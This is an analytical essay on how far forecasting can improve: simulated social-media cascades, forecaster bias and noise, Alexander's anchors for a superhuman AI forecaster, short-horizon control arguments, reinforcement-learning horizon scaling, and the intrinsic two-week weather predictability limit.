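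When all items were equally contagious, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the starting conditions could reach an R² of about 0.93 at realistic model settings. When contagiousness varied by just 15% between items, the maximum fell to 0.60, probably because the more contagious items spread more erratically. Imperfect knowledge also lowered the maximum. In one version with equally contagious items, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error in the forecaster's estimate of contagiousness rose from 20% to 30%.

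Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits are not far from the 0.48 they achieved. But they built the irreducible error into their simulation by treating every act of sharing as a random draw. On the real Twitter, a forecaster who knew which followers were online and what interested them could predict some of those acts. The simulation therefore gives a limit for someone who knows only how contagious an item is and who posts it first.

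### Measuring forecasters' own mistakes

No one has a credible simulation of world politics in which to repeat this exercise, but researchers can estimate how much of the error in political forecasts comes from the forecasters themselves. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates three influences on accuracy and illustrates them with a bet that two coin tosses will both be heads. A forecaster who sees the first toss has partial information and should say 50% if it is heads and 0% if it is tails. One who wrongly believes that the coin favors heads is biased. One who sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first adds noise, because the forecasts then vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the outcome.

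Satopää and colleagues applied this model to forecasts from a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Training, teamwork and the selection of top performers all improved accuracy, in each case mainly by reducing noise. To test the model, they also simulated forecasters who resembled the untrained participants. The simulation's settings let us calculate how much correcting each mistake would improve accuracy for events that happen 21% of the time.

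| Forecaster | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| With both bias and noise | 0.27 |
| With noise removed | 0.18 |
| With bias and noise removed | 0.15 |
| Always says 21% | 0.17 |

These forecasters have useful information but would be more accurate if they ignored it and stated the base rate. Removing their mistakes would cut their score by almost half, even if they learned no new facts.

This shows that untrained individuals have a lot of room to improve, but the best teams have much less. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simply averaging people's forecasts removes noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information. To go far below 0.15, forecasters would need to know more. We can't tell from the model how much more they could have known, because its standard of full information includes signals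 that appear only after the forecast.

Another method is to combine what different forecasters know. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) treats a forecast based on all their information as the upper limit for any combination of their forecasts. If two people start from even odds and each moves to 70% on independent evidence, the average of their forecasts is 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence should say 84%. If forecasts combined this way clearly beat the best individual forecaster, that forecaster was below the limit. This comparison doesn't show how well someone with new information could do.

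The method also works poorly when forecasters share information or differ greatly in ability. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus tournament in which a team of the ten best AI forecasters nearly tied with ten human professionals, trailing by 0.26 points per question. A team of all 274 AI forecasters trailed by 12.08 points. So even when adding forecasters doesn't improve the forecasts, better ones may still be possible.

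### Alexander's three anchors

No direct method gives a limit for world events, so Alexander tried analogies in an August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He took three past improvements as "anchors" and asked how good the best possible AI forecaster would be if it surpassed the best humans by a similar amount. He used an approximate scale based on Metaculus scores, where random guessing gets −20, the average person 0, professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He put the best team, Samotsvety, at 40 to 50.

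The anchor from prediction markets uses the finding by Goel and colleagues that the typical error of markets was 3–6% lower than that of simple models. Alexander assumed that the best possible AI would improve on the best humans by a similar amount. He converted this improvement into a Brier score and then into a Metaculus score of 56.

Alexander based one anchor on the best team, Samotsvety, and assumed that AI would beat it by as much as it beats ordinary professionals. Samotsvety scores about 50 by its own generous account of its record, which is 15 points above the professionals, so this anchor puts AI at 65.

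The chess anchor is based on how large a handicap a computer can give a top human player and still win. In 1997, when a computer first beat the world champion, an extra pawn would have given the human back the advantage. Computers can now give away about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounded up to three because the number may still be rising. He estimated that three pawns are worth about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then treated Samotsvety as the champion and the professionals as the grandmasters, and arrived at 85.

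Alexander then imagined a prediction market, dominated by very good human forecasters, that gives an event a 50% chance. If the event later happens, the best possible AI would on average have given it the probabilities below. The last two columns follow from those averages if the AI is calibrated.

| Anchor | Score | Average probability given to events that happen | Example of forecasts with that average | Brier score (market: 0.25) |
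|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets | 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.23 |
| Best team | 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.22 |
| Chess | 85 | 62% | 74% or 26% | 0.19 |

An average of 54% hides larger differences between questions. An AI could reach it by dividing the events that the market puts at 50% into two equal groups, with chances of 64% and 36%. Most of the events that happened would come from the first group and the rest from the second, so the average probability the AI gave them would be about 54%.

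Alexander acknowledges that his conversions are rough. He did some with the help of AI, and the scale is not linear. The results also depend heavily on Samotsvety's score, which a reviewer of the post suggested would be closer to 40 in messier conditions. At 40, the team would be only 5 points ahead of the professionals, and the second anchor would fall from 65 to 45. For chess, adding three times the team's lead to its score gives 55 if the team scores 40 and 95 if it scores 50. Alexander's figure of 85 matches neither, although combining a score of 40 with the 15-point lead from a score of 50 would produce it.

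Alexander also mentions an AI model's estimate that perfect chess might be worth up to five pawns more than grandmaster play. With the team at 50, a five-pawn gain would imply a forecasting score of 125, which is better than perfect, so gains on this scale can't keep adding up linearly.

Some readers of Alexander's draft objected that chess programs can learn from millions of games against themselves, while forecasters have to wait to see what happens. Alexander replied that this affects how quickly AI can improve, but not how far humans are from the best possible play. That is a fair answer, but the analogy has a more serious problem. Chess players see the whole board and the rules involve no chance, so a perfect player could avoid every mistake, whereas forecasters lack many relevant facts, some of which don't exist yet. We can therefore learn little about the irreducible error in political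 forecasting from a large gap between humans and perfect play in chess.

The choice of anchor determines the answer. All three anchors assume that a substantial past improvement will happen again. Someone who chose tic-tac-toe, which people already play almost perfectly, would conclude that there is no headroom. The anchors show what different amounts of headroom would look like, but they are not evidence for any particular amount.

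The trend in AI scores may provide better evidence. Alexander put the best AI forecaster at about 30 in August 2026 and had earlier estimated that AI was gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, AI would pass 50 in mid-2028 and reach 56 around the start of 2029. If scores flattened near 40 even as models got much better, the case that forecasters have a lot of room to improve on these questions would be considerably weaker. Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top humans.

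### Long-range questions with little irreducible error

Averages over many questions may also hide large differences in how much forecasts could improve. Alexander responds to Reeves's comparison with next month's weather, made in AGI Friday, with the question of whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. He thinks someone who truly understood AI would know whether more computing power will keep making it better, and someone who truly understood economics would know whether cheap AI labor will replace human workers or make them more productive. If so, a sufficiently intelligent forecaster could be almost certain of the answer decades ahead, barring something like an asteroid strike. No amount of understanding would give similar certainty about a match between two equal teams, even on the morning of the game.

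The argument is plausible because a distant event can be easier to predict than a near one. A close match can be decided by one bounce of the ball, while the effects of a technology depend partly on lasting facts about nature and on millions of separate decisions, whose individual quirks may largely cancel out. But laws, wars and the choices of a few powerful people also affect how a technology spreads, and these may be no easier to forecast than other political events.

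The wording of the question matters too. Yan and Rahal note that forecasting whether someone will have a child is a different problem from forecasting when. Similarly, a forecaster might be nearly sure that AI will eventually take most jobs but very unsure whether it will do so before 2050.

Long-range forecasts are also hard to check, since the answer to Alexander's question may not be known for more than twenty years. As indirect evidence, he says that AI experts have outperformed superforecasters on earlier forecasts about AI. If he is right, the superforecasters were below the limit on those questions, partly because they lacked knowledge that other people already had.

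## The view that the gains move to short horizons and to control

Other writers accept that long-range forecasts will stay poor but doubt that this matters much. An agent that can observe the results of its actions and correct its mistakes seldom needs to know what will happen far ahead. On this view, greater intelligence helps by making predictions about the next few steps more accurate and by improving control.

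### Von Neumann's remark about unstable processes

Supporters like to quote a line attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." According to Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*, the wording is the physicist Freeman Dyson's. He was describing von Neumann's idea in his book *Infinite in All Directions*, where he recalled a talk that von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950.

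Dyson remembered a talk about the weather in which von Neumann hoped that large enough computers would solve the problems of meteorology, even though small disturbances can change the weather. That hope is not evidence that anyone can control an unstable process.

### How speed, prediction and force replace one another

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, made the fullest argument for this view in reply to AI Impacts' pinball calculation. Branwen's main claim is that speed of response, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. For example, a robot with a high-speed camera can win at rock-paper-scissors without any theory of how people choose, because it detects the shape the human hand is forming and plays the winning move in time.

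The error-growth formula for chaotic systems gives a rough idea of the exchange rate. Suppose a controller measures a system with error d0 and corrects it at intervals of w. Between corrections the error grows at the rate r, so each correction must be about as large as

d0·exp(rw).

If errors double every second and the measurement error is 1 millimetre, a controller that acts every three seconds needs to push the system by 8 millimetres, and one that acts every ten seconds needs to push it by about a metre. Measuring eight times more precisely, or pushing eight times further, would let the first controller wait only three seconds longer between actions.

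Branwen also argues that the sensitivity that makes a system hard to forecast lets small interventions have large effects. If the flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, a flap somewhere else could prevent one. Branwen adds that a system so sensitive at some points must be insensitive at others, so a controller can concentrate on the sensitive ones.

This part of the argument is weaker. The effect of a small push grows over time, but the error in the original measurement grows at the same rate. A push much smaller than that error therefore barely shifts the odds, and whoever makes it can't tell which push would help. In some chaotic systems, small errors also grow from every starting point. For example, if each step doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops anything before the decimal point, it also doubles any small error in that number.

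Finally, Branwen argues that a capable agent models only what its goal requires. Given a choice between a chaotic environment and a button that always gives the maximum reward, the agent should press the button, and it never has to learn how the chaotic environment works. A Go program may beat two professionals even if it can't predict which of them would win a game against the other. People could reduce hurricane damage without forecasting each storm by changing the tax and insurance rules that subsidize building on the coast. They would need only the safe prediction that hurricanes will keep coming.

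But intelligence plays a smaller role in some of these examples. Branwen notes that the systems that confine hot plasma in experimental fusion reactors are very fast but not very smart. If speed can replace prediction, it can replace some of the intelligence that prediction requires. Greater intelligence would then matter most for designing such controllers and for noticing options like the insurance rules.

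### Millner and Heyen's model

In *Prediction*, the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen (2021) made the case for short horizons mathematically by modeling how much accuracy at each lead time is worth to someone who can keep adjusting.

In each period, the agent inherits a position, such as a firm's level of output, and chooses a new one. The best position for that period is a number θ, which the agent learns only after choosing. Apart from a constant factor, the cost of the period is

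(new position − θ)² + α·(new position − old position)².

The first term is the cost of being in the wrong place, and the second is the cost of moving, which rises with α. Because the change is squared, one move of 10 costs twice as much as two moves of 5. Millner and Heyen give the example of a firm that can handle a small rise in demand with overtime but must hire people and buy machinery to handle a large one. The squared cost favors long-range forecasts, since early warning lets the firm move gradually.

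The agent also receives new forecasts of every future period as time passes. Its best policy is a weighted average of its old position and its current estimates of θ for this period and all later ones. If α is 1 and each period counts 5% less than the one before, the formula gives these weights:

| What the agent considers | Weight |
|---|---|
| Its old position | 39% |
| Best position this period | 39% |
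| Best position next period | 14% |
| Best position the period after that | 5% |
| All later periods | 3% |

A two-period example shows what the forecasts are worth. A firm starts with output at 0, measured relative to its usual level. The best output is 0 in period 1 and either 10 or −10 in period 2, with equal probability. Without a forecast, the firm's best choice is to stay at 0, and it pays 10² = 100 in period 2.

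With a short-range forecast, the firm learns the direction just before it chooses its output for period 2. If α is 1 and the answer is 10, the firm moves to 5. It pays 5² for the remaining gap and 5² for the move, or 50 in all. With a long-range forecast, the firm learns the direction before period 1. It then moves to 2 in the first period and to 6 in the second, for a total cost of 40.

The next table repeats the calculation for other adjustment costs. Its last column shows how often a long-range forecast that the firm cannot update must be right to be worth as much as a perfect short-range one.

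| α | Cost with short-range forecast | Cost with long-range forecast | Short-range saving as a share of long-range saving | Long-range accuracy needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 8 | 99% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 83% | 96% |
| 3 | 75 | 63 | 68% | 91% |
| 10 | 91 | 84 | 57% | 88% |

A perfect long-range forecast is always worth more here, because it gives the firm the same information earlier. But the perfect short-range forecast provides at least half of that saving, however expensive it is to move. Real long-range forecasts are usually less accurate. If α is 1, a long-range forecast that is right 75% of the time saves only 15, compared with 50 for the perfect short-range forecast.

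Models with only a few periods can be biased towards short-range forecasts because they have room for more of them than long-range ones. A model with ten periods has room for ten forecasts one step ahead but only one forecast ten steps ahead. This bias doesn't arise in the example, which has a single uncertain event, or in Millner and Heyen's model, where the periods continue forever.

In a 2018 draft, Millner and Heyen gave the agent a hypothetical, limited amount of forecast precision to divide among lead times. The agent allocated most of it to forecasts one to four periods ahead, even when uncertainty rose steeply with distance, and very little to forecasts beyond ten periods, even when adjustment was very expensive. Valuing each lead time separately can make long-range forecasts look more valuable, because the distant future is more uncertain and so there is more to learn about it. But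 later short-range forecasts can correct the errors of earlier long-range ones, so an agent that will receive good short-range forecasts has little use for long-range ones.

Short-range accuracy is therefore worth more when the agent can change course often and fairly easily. Long-range accuracy matters more as changing course gets harder, and it is essential for decisions the agent can make only once. The American Economic Association's *How valuable are long-run predictions?* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who must choose their crops at the start of the season and can't switch if the weather is bad.

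The model supports the view's claim about short horizons but not its claim about control, because the model's agent adapts to a world it cannot influence. Millner and Heyen think the model fits a town adapting to climate change but not the world's efforts to limit climate change. Branwen cites the model to support the claim that people who can control outcomes need long-range forecasts less, but the agent controls only its own position.

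The squared cost is also the same for equal mistakes in either direction, and no mistake in the model prevents further decisions. A firm that can go bankrupt, or a country that can lose a war, may care far more about early warning of a few disasters than the model implies.

### Horizon length and the cost of learning

An agent also has to learn how to act, and long horizons may make that harder. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and the longer the horizon, the harder it is to tell which action led to a reward. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much harder learning becomes.

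Hilton and colleagues used a toy task in which the program saw a random handwritten digit at each step. They varied the horizon h, the number of steps over which the program counted rewards when judging an action. Their theory predicted that

training data needed = A + B·h,

where A comes from the difficulty of the task itself and B·h from the difficulty of assigning credit. The results fit this closely except at short horizons and for larger models. If A were 900 and B were 10, for example, extending the horizon from 10 to 100 steps would raise the data needed from 1,000 to 1,900, which is much less than tenfold. At very long horizons, however, the second part dominates and the data needed grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

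The digits were random, so the program's actions had no effect on what it saw next, and it never had to explore or plan. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a discussion of the paper on the Alignment Forum, adds that the result does not account for tasks that rarely give any reward, which could need more data. Branwen suggests that most real tasks may resemble pinball in having a large A and a small B·h, but the experiment does not test this.

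Later experiments used tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones, and long horizons often made learning these tasks much harder. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, trained simulated robots on up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount. None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the hardest. Making one method's model up to 35 times larger did not fix the problem. Many such methods estimate the value of each step from their own estimate for the next, so errors accumulate. Methods that shortened the chain of estimates or divided the task into subgoals improved much more as the data grew.

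Language models have a similar problem. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested a small model that solved single school mathematics problems 83% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, it would have solved 57% of chains of three problems in which each answer feeds into the next, but it solved only 20%. Training that progressed from single problems to chains of three raised this to 38%, while training only on chains of five did not improve performance on long chains. Motwani and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the data needed grows exponentially with chain length when a model trains only on full-length chains, but much more slowly when it starts with short ones.

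The amount of training needed also depends on the type of reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, found that the number of training steps grew as a power of the depth of a logical proof. For simple if-then rules the power was 1.05, so doubling the depth about doubled the training steps. For the richest logic they tried it was 2.60, so doubling the depth multiplied the steps by about six.

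Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, studied how many steps models could look ahead without writing out their reasoning. Their fitted curves flattened at 51, 82 and 235 steps for models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. The ceiling rose with model size, which is some evidence that more capable systems can plan further ahead when the rules are known.

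The method can matter as much as the horizon. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a new method performed about as well when a simulated maze became four times larger, while an older method's success rate fell below 30%. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) accurately predicted the results of larger training runs in two games, but argues that no such scaling law holds for arbitrary environments.

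Later results have not established the simple sum found by Hilton and colleagues as a general law, but they support the idea that agents can often cope with a long task by breaking it into shorter ones. Most of these results come from tasks with fixed rules and clear answers, and they measure how much training it takes to learn a long chain of steps. They provide little evidence about wars or markets, where some of the information an agent would need does not exist yet.

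### Irreversible choices, late effects and rivals

Some choices cannot be reversed. If the firm in the two-period example must choose a single output for both periods, the short-range forecast is worthless because it arrives after the decision. A perfect long-range forecast still reduces the cost from 100 to 67 when α is 1. An intelligent planner can sometimes avoid this problem by renting a building instead of buying it, or by testing a policy in one town first, but a war cannot be tried on a small scale before committing to it.

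Other actions take effect too late for short-range forecasts to guide them. If a factory takes three years to build, even a perfect forecast of next year's demand is little help in deciding whether to start building. The owner needs a useful forecast at least three years ahead. Delays also make it harder to learn from mistakes, because the actor may make several similar decisions before seeing the results of the first.

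Rivals can also respond. The rock-paper-scissors robot wins because a person can't change their hand quickly enough, but it would not have this advantage against an identical robot. Barak and Edelman's argument about two competing firms applies here too. If the benefits of AI come mainly from short-range tasks, a firm with a human chief executive can get many of them by giving those tasks to AI tools. The all-AI firm gains a clear advantage only if waiting for human decisions makes its rival too slow, or if people are bad at choosing which tasks to delegate.

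### What a field must be like for the view to hold

The view is plausible in fields where an actor can observe what is happening and correct errors before they become too large to fix. Each action must take effect within the period that can be usefully forecast, and the actor must survive mistakes long enough to correct them. Rivals must also be unable to undo the corrections as fast as the actor makes them.

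Greater intelligence can bring large gains only if the actor is also held back by a lack of good ideas or good short-range forecasts. A shop that reorders stock every week meets most of these conditions, and better forecasts of next week's sales would help it directly. A health department that already knows how to stop an outbreak but lacks vaccines or legal authority would gain much less from a more intelligent adviser, unless the adviser could find a way to obtain them.

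## Weather: how far the two-week limit holds

Weather services provide unusually good evidence on the limits of forecasting, because they forecast the whole atmosphere every day and then check the results. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) found in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been gaining about one day of lead time per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005.

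Meteorologists usually track this progress by how well models predict the height at which air pressure falls to roughly half its sea-level value, about 5 kilometres up. They correlate the predicted departures from the seasonal average height with the actual ones and treat a correlation above 60% as useful. Zhang and colleagues report that, by this measure, the best model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gave useful forecasts about 7 days ahead around 1990 and about 10 days ahead by 2019. Hurricane forecasts improved at a similar pace. In 2016, the US National Hurricane Center's five-day forecasts of Atlantic storm positions had a smaller average error than its two-day forecasts had in 1990.

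### What paid for the extra days

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes. It starts from an estimate of the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each box, uses the laws of physics to calculate how they will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast date. Smaller boxes represent mountains, fronts and storms better, but they require more computation. Halving the length, width and height of each box gives 2³ = 8 times as many boxes. The time step must also be about half as long, because the calculation can break down if air or waves cross more than about one box in a single step. The forecast therefore takes 8 × 2 = 16 times as much computation.

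By the same arithmetic, ten times more computing power shortens each side of a box by only 44%. ECMWF narrowed its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. If it had refined the height and the time step in proportion, the computation would have grown about 300,000-fold. Forecasters also run an ensemble of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states to see how widely the outcomes vary, which multiplies the computation again.

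In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured how much forecasts by the US weather agency NOAA improved with computing power. NOAA's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Its average error in forecasting temperature three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a drop in error of about a third of a degree at every lead time from three to seven days. The table uses their fitted lines to compare lead times at the computing power where the three-day error is 3.0 degrees.

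| Days ahead | Average error (°F) | Reduction with ten times the computing power (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 0.30 |

Each extra day of lead time adds about half a degree of error, which takes one and a half tenfold increases in computing power to remove. NOAA therefore needed about 30 times as much computing power to forecast one day further ahead with the same accuracy. The figures in Bauer and colleagues imply an even larger increase, since weather services gained about a day per decade while their computing power grew about a hundredfold. *Pushing the complexity barrier* (2012) also found that the accuracy of German forecasts rose far more slowly than the computing power behind them. Returns diminished steeply but had not saturated, since NOAA's errors were still falling by about the same amount with each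 tenfold increase.

Some of the credit for better forecasts belongs to satellites, models and methods, which improved over the same decades as computing power. Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains 73–94% of the variation in NOAA's accuracy, but the statistics cannot separate its effect from those of the other improvements. They also count the algorithms needed to use the extra power as part of its contribution.

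ECMWF can better isolate one of the causes by running a version of its forecasting system frozen in 2006 on each new year's observations. Any trend in the old system's accuracy must come from better observations or from changes in the weather itself. Thorpe (2013), in *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts*, reports that the old system's six-day correlation rose by about 1.5 percentage points per decade after 2001, while the correlation for the system in daily use rose by about 7.5 points. Observations alone would then account for about a fifth of the progress. The rest came from better physics, smaller grid boxes and better data assimilation, which combines millions of observations with a recent forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere.

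Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, ranked the causes similarly. They credited model improvements most, with a large contribution from better starting states around 2000 and a smaller one from added observations. Both comparisons probably understate the contribution of observations, because both begin after satellites were in use and a system frozen in 2006 may not make full use of later instruments. The causes also reinforce one another, because a more accurate model can extract more information from the same satellite.

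The old system also helped to explain an apparent plateau. From late 2009, the correlation for ECMWF's main forecasts stopped rising for more than three years, although tests of each new version showed improvement. The old system's scores had jumped in 2009 and later fallen back. Because that system was frozen, the weather itself must have been unusually easy to predict at the start of the period, and this high starting point hid the later progress. Average errors in the main forecasts had mostly kept falling.

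### Why ever-smaller errors buy less time

The chaos formula from the start of the report allows forecasts to reach any distance ahead if the measurements are accurate enough. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may be less predictable than that. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, describes Lorenz's result as a fixed time horizon that no reduction in the initial uncertainty can extend.

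The argument depends on eddies, swirling motions in the atmosphere of every size from storm systems thousands of kilometres wide to gusts around a building. Small eddies turn over faster than large ones. An error in the small eddies soon disturbs eddies twice their size, which then disturb eddies twice as large again, until the error reaches the storm systems. Measuring smaller eddies delays this, but each halving of the smallest size measured adds less time than the one before.

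ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017) gives the standard calculation. Let k be the number of waves per unit of distance, so that a larger k means smaller eddies, and let E be the energy of the motion at that scale. Apart from a constant factor, the time an error needs to spread to eddies twice as large is

t = k^(−3/2)·E^(−1/2).

If energy falls with scale as k^(−p), then t is proportional to k^((p−3)/2). Lorenz's main case had p = 5/3, which makes t proportional to k^(−2/3). Halving the size of the eddies doubles k and multiplies t by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. If the largest eddies take a time T, the whole chain takes

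T·(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = T/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7T.

The sum never exceeds 2.7T, however many terms it has. If p were 3, every link would take the same time T, and the sum would grow without limit as terms were added. The table compares the two cases for eddies of up to 5,000 kilometres, with T set at five days for illustration.

| Size of the eddies where the error starts | Horizon if times shrink by 0.63 | Horizon if times are equal |
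|---|---|---|
| 5,000 km | 5.0 days | 5 days |
| 2,500 km | 8.1 days | 10 days |
| 1,250 km | 10.1 days | 15 days |
| 156 km | 12.7 days | 30 days |
| 5 km | 13.4 days | 55 days |
| 5 m | 13.5 days | 105 days |

Observing the whole atmosphere at a scale of 5 metres instead of 5 kilometres would extend the forecast limit by about two hours in the first case and by 50 days in the second. The real atmosphere lies between the two. Turnover times are roughly equal among the largest weather systems and get shorter at scales below a few hundred kilometres, so their total is longer than 2.7T but finite.

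It is less clear that errors at the smallest scales are the main limit on forecasts today. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensembles for two winter storms and found that the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that errors in the large-scale flow may often limit forecasts of regional weather before errors from the smallest scales can spread upward to affect them. If so, forecasters can still gain a good deal by measuring and modeling the large scales better.

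### Simulating the limit

In a twin experiment, meteorologists run a weather model from two almost identical starting states and record how long the runs stay more alike than two randomly chosen weather maps. They use a model because nobody can run the real atmosphere twice from nearly the same state. Both runs use the same model, so the small initial difference is the only source of error.

Zhang and colleagues based their estimates on experiments of this kind with ECMWF's 9-kilometre model. They ran ten-member ensembles from six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. When the starting states differed by as much as today's uncertainty, the runs lost all resemblance to one another after 10 to 12 days. When the differences were a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days. Errors grew similarly in a single pair of ten-day runs of a US model with 3-kilometre boxes.

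A 15-day forecast made on 24 December 2015 missed a severe cold spell in northern Europe. Zhang and colleagues then reran the model with the starting state changed by about a tenth of the usual uncertainty. The new forecast was for slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures were actually normal or slightly warm.

They described the growth of the error e, as a fraction of its maximum, with the equation

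de/dt = (a·e + b)(1 − e).

Here a is the ordinary error-growth rate, and b is a constant supply of error from thunderstorms and other small features. While e is small, the last factor is close to 1, and the time for an error to grow from e0 to the largest tolerable error D is about

T = (1/a)·ln[(a·D + b)/(a·e0 + b)].

This is the usual chaos formula when b = 0, but with any positive b, even a perfect starting state gives a finite horizon. For example, with a = 0.5 per day, b = 0.001 per day and D = 0.5, an initial error of 1% gives a horizon of 7.5 days. Cutting the error tenfold adds 2.8 days, and cutting it tenfold again adds 0.7 days. Removing the remaining error adds only about two hours.

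The limit also depends on the size of the weather feature. In the experiments with the smaller differences, features less than 200 kilometres across became unpredictable within three days, those under 400 kilometres within five, and those under 1,000 kilometres within ten.

Other twin experiments give somewhat longer horizons. Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, treats such results as an upper bound because they leave out model error and realistic starting errors. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* reports that errors in this work by Judt and others level off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Together, the experiments put the intrinsic horizon for day-to-day weather at roughly 15 to 20 days. All of these estimates depend on errors growing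 in the model as they do in the real atmosphere.

Some longer estimates use an easier test. ECMWF's *Forecast skill horizon* gives about 22 days for the northern hemisphere, which is how long an ensemble's probabilities remain even slightly better than the long-run average. The ten-day practical horizon instead requires a single forecast to reach a correlation of 60%.

### Hindcasts that last a month

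In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged the two-week limit by working backwards from the weather that actually occurred. They used a small version of the AI model GraphCast, with grid boxes about 110 kilometres wide at the equator. It was trained on weather from 1979 to 2015, and they tested it on 2020.

The researchers started each run from ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather from observations. They ran GraphCast forward two days and compared its output with the actual weather. The software then calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error and changed all of them slightly to reduce it. After up to 100 rounds of adjustment, the researchers lengthened the comparison by three days and repeated the process.

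They did this for 732 hindcasts, or forecasts of past weather, starting at midnight and noon on every day of 2020. The comparison covered 14 days. On day 10, the adjusted hindcasts had 86% less squared error on average than hindcasts from the original starting states. The smallest improvement in any hindcast was 77%. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and extended the comparison to 32 days. Those hindcasts stayed above the 60% correlation until day 27.5, and their advantage remained statistically detectable until day 33. On day 15 they were about as accurate as the unadjusted ones on day 5.

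No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments required knowing the weather of the following weeks. The doubling rule from the discussion of control shows why hindsight helps so much. Each step uses up one binary digit of the starting number, so someone who knows only the first three digits can forecast about three steps. After watching 30 steps, the same person can work out 30 digits and find a starting number that reproduces all of them.

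The adjustments also don't provide an easy way to improve forecasts. Adding the average adjustment to every starting state cut the error by only 1–2%, because most of each adjustment was specific to that day's weather. Adjustments to temperature and wind had little resemblance to those from a day or two earlier. In the version fitted to 14 days of weather, errors began to grow at the ordinary rate as soon as those 14 days ended. The advantage disappeared near day 30, about 16 days after the last weather used in the fitting, which is close to the usual limit.

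Still, the result is some evidence that the intrinsic horizon can exceed two weeks. If small disturbances always scrambled the large-scale weather within that time, no starting state should let a model with 110-kilometre boxes follow the real atmosphere for a month. Vonich and Hakim conclude that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly. Their adjustments were no larger than typical errors in estimates of the current weather. On average, the adjustments strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other evidence suggests that this circulation is too weak in ERA5. Vonich and Hakim could also adjust only about 1.6% as many numbers as they were trying to match, far too few to memorize the outcome.

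But a starting state can also produce a good hindcast by containing errors that cancel the model's later mistakes. To test for this, Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. Its improvement peaked at 21% on day 4, when GraphCast's was 62%, and some individual forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather may have improved less partly because it accepts only one of the two starting snapshots that GraphCast uses. But the gap suggests that much of GraphCast's improvement came from cancelling the model's own errors rather than from finding the true state of the atmosphere.

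### The fast error growth that AI models miss

GraphCast may also be poorly suited to finding the limit. In physics-based models, very small errors grow extremely fast at first, as Lorenz's argument predicts. Several groups have found that AI models lack this fast early growth.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the difference to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI model trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, but its errors grew about eight times more slowly than those in the true system. When they trained the model on every variable at every time step, the fast error growth appeared and the forecasts became about seven times less accurate.

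They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the 1-hour version did so for only 2.0 days, and small errors grew much faster in it. Part of the difference may arise because the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and can add a little error at each one.

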